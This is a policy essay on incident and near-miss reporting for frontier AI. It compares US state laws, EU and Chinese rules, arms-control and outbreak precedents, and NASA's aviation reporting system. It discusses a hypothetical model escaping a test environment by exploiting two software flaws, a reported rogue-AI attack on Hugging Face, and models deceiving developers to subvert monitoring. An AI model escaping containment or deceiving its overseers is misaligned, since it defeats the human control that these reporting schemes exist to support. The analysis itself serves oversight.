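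But both models assume that states already know how much danger a given level of safety brings. A near-miss provides new information about that danger. A rival that learns its containment is weaker than it thought has a reason to be more careful, whatever it learns about anyone's capability. The race models are therefore a good argument for leaving information about capability out of a report, but a weak argument for withholding the rest.

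A government might also want to tell a rival about a pause. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models AI firms that share the risk of a disaster. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out for the others to stop first. Credible news that a developer had halted training after an escape might therefore slow a rival more than any account of how the escape happened.

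### Outbreaks and biological weapons

Governments already notify each other of some nuclear accidents, but the history of reporting on disease outbreaks and biological weapons shows more clearly what happens when states are supposed to report on themselves.

Since 2007 the International Health Regulations have required governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency. An event must be reported if it meets any two of four criteria: it seriously affects public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, and it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. Because the risk of restrictions counts toward the duty to report, the governments most clearly required to report often stand to lose the most by doing so.

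South Africa faced travel bans after it reported a new coronavirus variant on November 24, 2021. WHO named the variant Omicron two days later. Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five of its neighbors on November 25, and the United States announced restrictions on eight countries in the region the next day. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at sequencing genomes. Dutch health officials later found Omicron in samples taken on November 19 and 23, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. Britain lifted its ban in mid-December, and the United States lifted its restrictions at the end of the month.

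In the inequality, c and v were close to zero, d was very large, and most of the benefit went to other countries. South Africa reported the variant even though a selfish government might have kept quiet. It had a legal duty to report, and its scientists were used to publishing what they found. It was also unlikely to keep the variant secret, because laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had sequenced it too. WHO may also act on unofficial information. On December 31, 2019, its staff found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and the next day they asked the Chinese government for details. A developer can hide an escape that leaves no trace outside the laboratory much more easily than a country can hide an epidemic.

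The Omicron case also shows that other governments largely determine d. The Regulations require a country that imposes strict travel measures to explain its reasons to WHO, but countries face no penalty for ignoring this requirement. The United States and China could promise not to respond to a near-miss report with sanctions or public accusations, but each would have to believe that the other would keep the promise despite domestic pressure.

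The Biological Weapons Convention relies on declarations that its members have exchanged annually since 1987. They now cover high-containment laboratories, biodefense programs, outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programs. For most of the period since 1987, fewer than half of the members filed in a typical year. In 2010 about 70 of 163 (43%) filed, and the share has since risen to somewhat more than half. These figures overstate how much members disclose, because a form stating that there is nothing to declare counts as a declaration. Many of the countries that don't file probably have little to declare and no staff to fill in the forms. As in Dye's account, other members can therefore infer very little from a country's failure to file.

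The contents are no more reliable. The Soviet Union filed declarations while running an enormous secret program to make biological weapons. It had blamed tainted meat for a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk that killed at least 66 people, and President Yeltsin did not admit until 1992 that the military was responsible. The United States left out some secret biodefense projects, which The New York Times revealed in 2001. Nobody checks the declarations, and members that don't file face no real consequences. For most members k must be small, since they can neither verify the declarations nor do much with them.

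### False reports and repeated dealings

A government might also send a false report to look stronger than it is or to make its rival slow down. Boasting can backfire. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he hoped the United States would give up the race, but American officials believed they were behind and built missiles faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

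A rival can check some of a report's claims for itself. If the reporting government says a certain kind of relay server was at fault, the rival's engineers can test their own. They can't check how capable the escaped model was, or even that it existed. So the part of a report that is most useful for safety is often the easiest to verify, and after several warnings from a government turn out to be right, the rival will more readily believe the next one.

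Omitted reports are harder to deal with. Suppose that both governments face the numbers for the redacted report in every round. If both report, each gains 5 − 4 = 1 per round. A government that keeps quiet while its rival reports gains 2, because it still receives k and pays nothing. If the rival discovers the omission, it ends the exchange, and neither side gains anything from then on. Let p be the chance of discovery and δ the weight that a government gives to the next round relative to the present one. An omission gains 1 now and risks, with probability p, the loss of future gains worth δ / (1 − δ). Honest reporting therefore pays if

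pδ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1

For the exchange to last, the rival has to discover at least one omission in nine if δ = 0.9, and all of them if δ = 0.5. Repeated dealings can therefore sustain an exchange between patient governments that have independent sources of information, such as leaks, intelligence or outside researchers. They do very little when p, the chance of discovery, is close to zero. Years of annual declarations did not expose the Soviet biological weapons program. Britain and the United States learned of its scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would make reports faster but would not make omissions more likely to be discovered.

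A government may also lose patience if it expects to win or lose a decisive race within a year, because it then has little reason to care about later rounds. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) has a similar result for firms that can choose whether to disclose a first success, which may help their rivals. When firms are unsure how likely the project is to succeed, rivals can benefit only if the success comes soon after the competition begins. If the same holds for states, the United States and China would do better to start exchanging reports before either thinks the race is nearly over.

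Complete honesty may not be the best aim. In *Relational Communication*, Kolotilin and Li (2019) studied a sender and a receiver who interact repeatedly and can make voluntary payments. The sender can always be fully honest in equilibrium, but if the receiver reacts very strongly to news, both do better when the sender groups extreme cases together. Two rival governments might similarly agree to report "a containment failure, now fixed" without saying how bad it was. The rival would have less reason to panic, but would find it harder to tell which reports need urgent attention.

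## Why companies hold back and what the law makes them report

The official in the invented example knows about the forty-minute escape only because the company reported it. The company could easily have kept quiet, and in most places that would have been legal.

### What a company stands to lose

Companies have reason to worry about competitors, who could learn from a report much of what a rival government's analysts would and would get the safety lesson for free. Suppose a report costs the company $3 million in lost advantage and staff time, and saves each of four competitors $5 million. The industry gains $17 million overall, but the company has no commercial reason to report unless somebody compels it or it expects the others to report too.

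Customers and investors may also penalize companies that report honestly. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers may learn that one reported three escapes last year and the other reported none, without knowing how hard the second one looked for them. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, argued almost the opposite in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). He said that without good government statistics, even the most responsible company will be blamed for harm done by the least responsible one. If he is right, careful companies benefit from reporting, but mainly when every company has to report.

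People disagree more sharply about how reporting would affect the risk of lawsuits. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that a national incident database could open companies to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society argued that it would protect them, because a company that took part in safety monitoring and learned from other firms' incidents could show a court that it had acted reasonably. Her argument seems right for a company that found a fault and fixed it. It is much weaker for a company that carried on despite warnings, because its own report would help prove what it knew and when. The companies with the most alarming near-misses may therefore have the strongest legal reasons not to report them.

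Companies also worry about regulators, because news of failures can bring new rules. In September 2026, amid alarm over AI systems that had escaped control, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to develop new safety plans. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Two months later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out the state's next steps toward mandatory safety standards. But companies don't always resist new rules. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported that OpenAI had asked the state in August to expand the safeguards in its law. One possible reason is that a rule for everyone hurts a company less than being the only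 one to admit failures. OpenAI had also just had a very public failure, and may have wanted to help write rules it expected anyway.

### Antitrust and the subscribers' lawsuit

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under that law. They allege that public statements by the companies' leaders supporting slower AI development amounted to an unlawful agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

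The subscribers may find it hard to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behavior by competitors does not by itself show that they conspired. Several executives can urge a slowdown because they are all worried, without having agreed to do so. But a company has to pay its lawyers even if it wins, and those lawyers may now want fewer calls between rival safety teams.

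A court would normally weigh the effect on competition before condemning companies for exchanging technical information, such as details of a faulty relay server. An agreement to release models more slowly is very different because it limits what customers can buy. Sharing safety news carries more legal risk when the news includes business plans. If the company in the example tells a competitor that it has paused training until March, it also reveals something about its release schedule. It could reduce the risk by describing the fault and the fix without giving dates.

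Congress said in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 that companies do not break antitrust law merely by exchanging information about cyber threats. A House draft would extend the act through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The act might cover reports of a model escaping through a software flaw, but probably not reports of a model's general tendency to deceive its developer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), and most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but said they would welcome guidance from regulators.

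Antitrust concerns do little to explain why a company would keep a near-miss from its own government, because a company that reports alone to a public agency has made no agreement with a competitor. They give companies a reason not to tell each other about near-misses, but companies' other worries matter more for what officials learn.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A company's lawyers and executives decide what it tells the government, but its safety staff usually know about a near-miss first. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. It denied that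 the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers reject this account and say OpenAI put its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

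The public accounts don't show which side is right. A company needs rules about sensitive information, since it can also leak from an evaluator's computers. But whichever side is right, the dispute may make other employees more cautious. If they can't tell which messages to an outside evaluator are acceptable, their safest course is to send fewer.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, protects some employees who speak up, but the protection has gaps. It forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against an employee who takes certain concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR. This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe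 either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who sees a brief, contained escape might not be sure of either. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

SB 53 does more for reporting inside the company. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, and must send monthly updates on the company's response to anyone who uses it. This may help concerns reach the directors, but it does not require the directors to pass them on.

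### What five sets of rules require

Of the three American state laws that require frontier developers to report incidents, only California's is in force, since January 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the amendment that finalized the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. That act also takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its requirements for published safety frameworks and independent audits take effect a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

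The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Under its timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules for these models a year later. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can comply. China has no single law on AI incidents. The closest general requirement to one is in its national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on November 1, 2025.

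| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Do events without harm count? | Who may see the report | May it go abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises that risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | Only the deception case | Exempt from public-records requests; the state may send it to the legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies | Foreign governments are not on the list |
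| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief that an incident occurred; same 24-hour rule | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Only the deception case | Exempt from public-records requests; the office may send it to "other governmental entities" | Unclear, because the act does not define that term |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | Only the deception case | Exempt from public-records requests; same onward recipients as California | Foreign governments are not on the list |
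| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" in the act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the event | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Generally not, but the code's timetable includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying out its own weights | Authorities with a legal duty of confidentiality | Yes, to regulators in countries that have a suitable confidentiality arrangement |
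| China's cybersecurity incident measures | Harm to networks, systems or data above an official severity threshold | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other companies | The provincial internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | No | The regulators, which pass serious cases to the national level | No express provision |

The forty-minute escape would probably trigger none of these duties. The American laws come closest to covering it, but their deception clause applies only if the model used deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The model in the example escaped by combining two software flaws. A lawyer for the company could argue that exploiting those flaws is not deception, and that the alarm went off because the model had not hidden what it was doing.

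The same definition missed a much more serious event. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called it a mistake to settle for a narrower law than the one Newsom vetoed. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that injures nobody and does less damage than that counts only if it fits the deception clause. New York and Illinois have copied the definition almost word for word. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the way California carries out its law to have effects around the world, so a gap in this definition could spread further.

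Near-misses could also reach the state through the confidential summaries that all three laws require from large developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million. These summaries cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, and are due every three months by default. A company's framework must cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight, so an escape could well appear in the next summary. But the company decides how to assess the risk and what to include in the summary, which may not contain the details that an engineer elsewhere would need.

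The deadlines also differ in when they start. California's 15 days start when the company discovers a critical safety incident, so a company still debating whether its model deceived it could argue that it hasn't discovered one yet. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start as soon as the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which makes the start harder to put off.

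The fines in California and New York are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of that revenue. The EU can fine the same company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $300 million, for breaching its duties on general-purpose models. The penalty clauses in California and New York also cover only large developers, so a smaller developer must report but faces no fine under those clauses if it doesn't.

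### Where the reports can go next

A report to California does not automatically reach the federal government, which would have to send any message to Beijing. The state "may" forward incident reports to the federal government, but must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Illinois has the same rule. New York can choose to share reports with other government bodies. The federal government could therefore learn of an event weeks after a state agency did, or not at all.

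The confidentiality clauses also offer only limited protection. They exempt reports from public-records requests to the state, but they do not stop a plaintiff from demanding the same facts from the company in a lawsuit. Once a copy reaches a federal agency, federal disclosure law applies to it instead of state law. None of these laws would require a foreign government to keep the report secret.

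Congress may override or suspend the state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The House draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech. If Congress removed the state reporting duties without creating a federal one, American officials would know less than they do now. All three states let a company comply by following a federal reporting rule that the state has approved as at least equivalent. New York also requires that it receive a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities.

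The European rules are the only ones in the table that expressly provide for sending confidential information abroad. The AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange it with foreign regulators under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. Such a clause would be a useful model for Washington, though the EU seems more likely to reach an agreement of this kind with Britain than with China. The Code of Practice also calls for companies to reassess their safety frameworks after certain near-misses. The AI Office might therefore learn of a near-miss indirectly, even though the company has no duty to report it as a serious incident.

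China's deadlines are by far the shortest, but they apply to damage that has already occurred. If the escape had happened in a Chinese laboratory and done no harm, the incident measures would not have required a report. The rules on generative AI would not have helped much either, because they apply to services offered to the public and their reporting duty mainly covers illegal content. The government might still have learned about the flaws that the model exploited, because the 48-hour rule on software flaws would have applied if the isolation software was a Chinese company's product. Officials could then have received the information most useful to an attacker without learning that an AI model had escaped. They may also learn more through informal contact than the legal texts suggest, since Chinese companies have to register many models with the internet regulator before releasing them.

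### How many countries cover near-misses

The gap exists beyond the United States and China. In the World Internet Conference's November study, only six of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses, although 13 of the 24 were high-income. Seven had such arrangements for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises, but 16 had them for identifying and monitoring risks. Governments seem better at monitoring risks themselves than at getting companies to report them.

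Even six may be too high a figure for near-misses. The study scores incident reporting and near-miss sharing as one indicator, so a country might score well with an incident law that ignores near-misses. The figure could also be too low, because the researchers used public information up to August 31, 2026, and would have missed any confidential channel. They also left out military AI.

The World Internet Conference recommends building on the OECD's common format for incident reports and testing reporting procedures in small, controlled pilots. This is sensible, but a common format will not produce near-miss reports if national laws do not require them.

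### Mandatory, voluntary or both

The main argument for a legal duty to report is that voluntary systems give a distorted picture of incidents. Before the state laws existed, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, looked at other sectors in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. It found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. In cybersecurity, the American government had moved from voluntary standards toward mandatory reporting in selected areas.

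The distortion can even make a careful company look more dangerous than a careless one. Suppose a careful developer has ten near-misses in a year and reports eight, while a careless one has twenty and reports one. Officials who see only the reports, whether at home or in a rival government, will think the careful developer is eight times as dangerous, although it had half as many near-misses.

Thierer objects that a sweeping reporting duty would burden companies and produce a lot of information that nobody can use. He would limit it to critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Lawyers may also end up writing any report that carries penalties, and it may say as little as the law allows. Engineers can learn more from a frank account. Not all supporters of mandatory disclosure want detailed regulation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated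 transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

Most proposals now combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. CSET recommends mandatory reports for specified incidents, voluntary reports for others, a channel for the public, and an independent agency to investigate the causes of serious cases. The Future Society's plan would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but would leave reports of near-misses voluntary. A public channel could be useful because outsiders have already found some of the strangest behavior by AI agents. California's law lets members of the public report critical safety incidents but does not require officials to review these reports.

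The usual hybrid leaves near-misses to voluntary reporting, where every reason for silence still applies. Requiring companies to report all of them would flood the recipients. A narrower rule might work better, such as requiring companies to report whenever an unreleased model reaches an outside network without permission. Staff can check whether this happened without judging how close the model came to a catastrophe. The rule would also cover events before release, which some policy thinking has neglected. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI after deployment, but both the Hugging Face attack and the invented escape began in tests.

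A duty to report what a company discovers gives it a reason to discover less. A developer with poor monitoring would have noticed nothing after forty minutes, and so would have had nothing to report. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring companies to keep test logs and letting auditors sample them. CSET suggests automated data collection. The Illinois audits could eventually help too, since the framework they check must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. But those incidents have the same narrow definition, so an auditor would have no particular reason to look for near-misses.

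How a government collects near-miss reports also affects what it can pass on. A company that reports voluntarily may stop if it learns that officials plan to send the details to Beijing. Under a mandatory rule, it has less choice about whether to report, but it can still choose how much to write. Officials should probably tell companies in advance which parts of a report might go abroad, even if some companies then disclose less.

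## Confidential reporting in aviation and the protection of its data across borders

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude was safe. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United told its own pilots about the near-miss, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

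### Why the reports go to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can fine pilots and suspend their licenses. It started a voluntary reporting program in 1975, but few pilots will describe their own violations to the agency that can ground them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does research on aviation but cannot punish anyone, to collect the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that if NASA handled the raw reports, the people who filed them would remain anonymous to the regulator, and more information would come in. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976.

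The FAA pays for the system but doesn't see the raw reports. It has promised not to ask for them, and in 2021 it said that NASA had never breached confidentiality. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems in other industries try to serve both learning and punishment, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. The drawback of separating them is that NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, so it has to persuade the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer to act.

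### From form to database

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes a typical report. Over California, a controller told him to "remain clear" of busy airspace. Another radio call drowned out part of the message, so he thought he was "cleared" to enter and briefly flew through a corner of it. The mistake had no consequences, but the same confusion could be dangerous on another day.

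NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's guidance show what happens to a report like his:

1. The pilot submits a form online or by post. Part of it, the identification strip, says who the pilot is and how to reach them. Airlines can also pass on reports from their own internal programs.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA sends it to the authorities with the pilot's name still on it.
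3. An analyst may call the pilot to clear up anything confusing.
4. NASA removes whatever could identify the pilot or anyone else in the report. It stamps the identification strip with the time, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy.
5. If the report describes a hazard, NASA sends a de-identified alert to an organization that can deal with it. Urgent alerts don't wait for the full analysis.
6. Analysts code the reports they have chosen for further study and add them to a public database. NASA then destroys the originals. FAA's *Business Rules* puts the share of reports that enter the database at under 20%.

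A report is therefore confidential while NASA knows who sent it, and becomes anonymous once NASA returns the strip. Until then NASA can ask the pilot questions, and afterwards it has no name to leak. An AI reporting body could copy this sequence fairly easily.

### The waiver of penalties

Pilots get two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement unless it concerns a crime or an accident. This is a form of use immunity. The FAA also waives the fine or suspension when it learns of a violation from another source, such as radar, if the pilot meets four conditions:

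- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked the qualifications or competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a controller reports a pilot for entering the wrong airspace. If the pilot wrote to NASA two days after the flight, the strip NASA returned proves it, and the pilot keeps their license. If the pilot wrote after 12 days, the FAA can suspend the license, although it can't use what the pilot told NASA. Even in the first case, the FAA may record a violation, which would rule out another waiver of the penalty for five years.

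The waiver is valuable because pilots know they may be caught anyway. One Chinese airline applies the same principle. Crew members who promptly report a mistake get the minimum penalty or none, while those caught later get a medium or heavy one. The airline also rewards useful reports. In 2015 it received more than 5,000 voluntary reports, and the number had at least doubled every year for about five years. These are the airline's own figures, and they don't separate the effect of lighter penalties from the effects of the rewards and its new mobile reporting app.

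### What the numbers measure

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) lists 11,992 reports for June 2026. NASA issued 35 alerts that month, about one for every 340 reports.

Much of the growth probably comes from easier ways of reporting, so it doesn't mean that flying has become thirty times as dangerous. In *參加「國際飛安自願報告系統2016年會」出國報告*, two Taiwanese officials, 任 and 楊 (2017), found that 75% of the reports reached NASA through airlines' own programs, 8% through a program for air traffic controllers, and only 17% directly. The number of reports also depends on the amount of flying. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

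The reports also overrepresent some groups. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 48% of those received in June 2026 and mechanics filed 2.4%, but maintenance may cause more than 2.4% of the hazards. Pilots are easier to catch than mechanics, so they probably have more reason to want the waiver. NASA doesn't verify the reports, and nobody knows how many similar events go unreported, so the database can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

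Coverage can be very good for some kinds of event. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. But a bird strike often leaves physical evidence, and nobody blames the pilot. Pilots probably report a smaller share of misheard clearances, which leave much less evidence and may be the pilot's fault. Most AI near-misses would be more like misheard clearances.

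There is strong evidence that ASRS finds real hazards, but its effect on the accident rate is unknown. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents its work has prevented. It says that its reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight. The reports have also led to many small repairs. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could have trouble seeing in bad weather. After another, the FAA arranged to correct a chart. But according to 任 and 楊, only 42% of the alerts that NASA sent between 2006 and 2015 received a reply (939 of 2,212). Some recipients may have fixed the problem without writing back.

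### Rules between governments

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets common rules in annexes to a 1944 treaty. Annex 13 covers accidents and "serious incidents", which it defines as incidents with a high probability of an accident. Governments therefore already must tell each other about the worst near-misses in civil aviation. The country where the event happened runs the investigation. It notifies ICAO, the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the operator's home country. Each of these countries may send a representative to the investigation.

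China applies these rules through the Ministry of Transport's 2020 regulation on aviation investigations, *民用航空器事件技术调查规定*. Foreign representatives may examine the wreckage, receive copies of documents and help read the recorders, but may not disclose findings without the investigators' consent. China must send ICAO and the countries concerned a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident. It should publish a final report within 12 months or give an update on each anniversary. The regulation exempts reports that Chinese law forbids investigators to publish.

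Annex 19, which took effect in 2013, deals with safety data more generally. It requires governments to protect information from voluntary reporting systems. With limited exceptions, they may not use it to discipline, sue or prosecute the employees involved, or release it to the public. ICAO had already listed these as improper uses in older guidance attached to Annex 13, *Legal Guidance for the Protection of Information from Safety Data Collection and Processing Systems*.

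Another clause in Annex 19 is more relevant to rival governments. If a country's data reveal a safety problem that would interest other countries, it must tell them as soon as possible. Before sharing the information, the governments must agree how to protect it. This order would suit AI well, since governments could agree who may read a report, and for what purpose, before any of them had an embarrassing incident to disclose. But ICAO can't fine a government that fails to share, and governments may declare that they depart from a standard.

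The European Union goes further inside its own borders. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report specified events within 72 hours, including many that did no harm. Their employers then have another 72 hours to inform the authorities. Employers may not punish people on the basis of a report they made, except for wilful misconduct or very serious negligence, and a similar rule limits what governments may do, subject to national criminal law. Governments remove the names and put the reports into a central European database, which aviation authorities in the EU can search. Interested parties from outside the EU have to apply to the European Commission for access. A duty to report near-misses can therefore coexist with protection for those who report them, but the EU's system depends on shared courts and regulators,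 which the United States and China don't have.

### Confidential systems in China and the United States

China has had a confidential reporting system for aviation since 2004. The Civil Aviation University of China runs it for the regulator. The Ministry of Transport's *民用航空安全信息管理规定* (2016), which governs aviation safety information, describes a process much like NASA's: staff check the report, contact the sender if necessary, remove identifying details and send out warnings. The Chinese system covers less than ASRS because airlines must report even minor events to the regulator within 48 hours, and the voluntary system takes only what falls outside mandatory reporting. The regulation calls the system non-punitive but doesn't set out a waiver like the FAA's. It also sets fines for companies and employees that disclose safety information without permission.

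The Ministry of Transport's new safety-management rules, *民用航空安全管理规定* (2025), took effect on July 1, 2026. They cite Annex 19 and require the regulator to set out principles for protecting safety data and their sources. How well the rules protect people who report their own mistakes will depend on those principles.

The American and Chinese systems both belong to the International Confidential Aviation Safety Systems Group. ATSB's *The International Confidential Aviation Safety Systems Group* also lists Taiwan's system as a member. The group helps new systems get started and exchanges safety information. Membership is by invitation, and observers may have to leave the room for sensitive discussions.

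In October 2016 the Chinese system hosted the group's annual meeting in Tianjin. Sixteen delegates from eight systems attended, including the American one. 任 and 楊, who attended for Taiwan, describe an American presentation on three aircraft cabin fires. The fires started in a card reader, a power bank that was charging and an e-cigarette that was switched off, and were all quickly brought under control. The Americans also said they had received 67 reports about drones in 2015, up from 52 the year before. At a public conference before the meeting, Chinese airlines explained how they manage safety. In their account, the Taiwanese officials replaced the airlines' names with letters to make the material less sensitive.

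So Americans have described near-misses to Chinese and Taiwanese officials in the same room. But no government had to admit a weakness, and a burning power bank is equally dangerous on any country's planes. The table shows what else can be shared across borders.

| Information | Who abroad can get it |
|---|---|
| NASA's newsletters and de-identified database | Anyone |
| Cases and totals presented at the group's meetings | The other member systems, and sometimes observers |
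| Notice of an accident or serious incident | ICAO and the countries that registered, operated, designed or built the aircraft |
| Wreckage, recorder data and documents | Those countries' representatives, who may not disclose findings without consent |
| The EU's database of reports | Applicants whom the EU approves, for a stated use |
| The name of someone who reported confidentially to NASA | Nobody |

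### China Eastern Flight 5735

On March 21, 2022, China Eastern Flight 5735 dived from 29,000 feet into a mountain in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. The aircraft was a Boeing 737-800, designed and built in the United States, which gave the US a right to take part in the investigation. The flight data recorder went to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). According to Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735*, four American engineers and six Chinese officials prepared the report on the recorders. Particle News reported that the Americans also recovered four cockpit voice recordings, sent them to China and kept no copies.

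The engineers cooperated even though relations between the two governments were poor, but the public didn't see the data for four years. American law forbids the NTSB from releasing records from a foreign investigation until the other country publishes its final report or two years have passed since the accident, whichever comes first. The NTSB released its data on May 1, 2026, in response to a freedom of information request.

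The data show someone probably shut off the fuel to both engines on purpose. Both switches moved to "cutoff" almost simultaneously, and a safety consultant quoted in the San Mateo Daily Journal explains that they lock in place and are hard to move by accident. The data don't show who moved them or why, and the recorder stopped at about 26,000 feet, when the power failed.

China had earlier denied that the crash was intentional and said it had found no technical or weather problems before the flight, according to Insurance Business' *Chinese authorities accused of cover-up over China Eastern crash*. When the American data came out in May 2026, China still had not published a final report. Bloomberg's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Deliberate Fuel Cutoff* (2026) reports that China cited national security. Outsiders can't test that explanation without seeing the report. Embarrassment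 seems at least as likely, since fuel switches on a passenger jet have little to do with military secrets.

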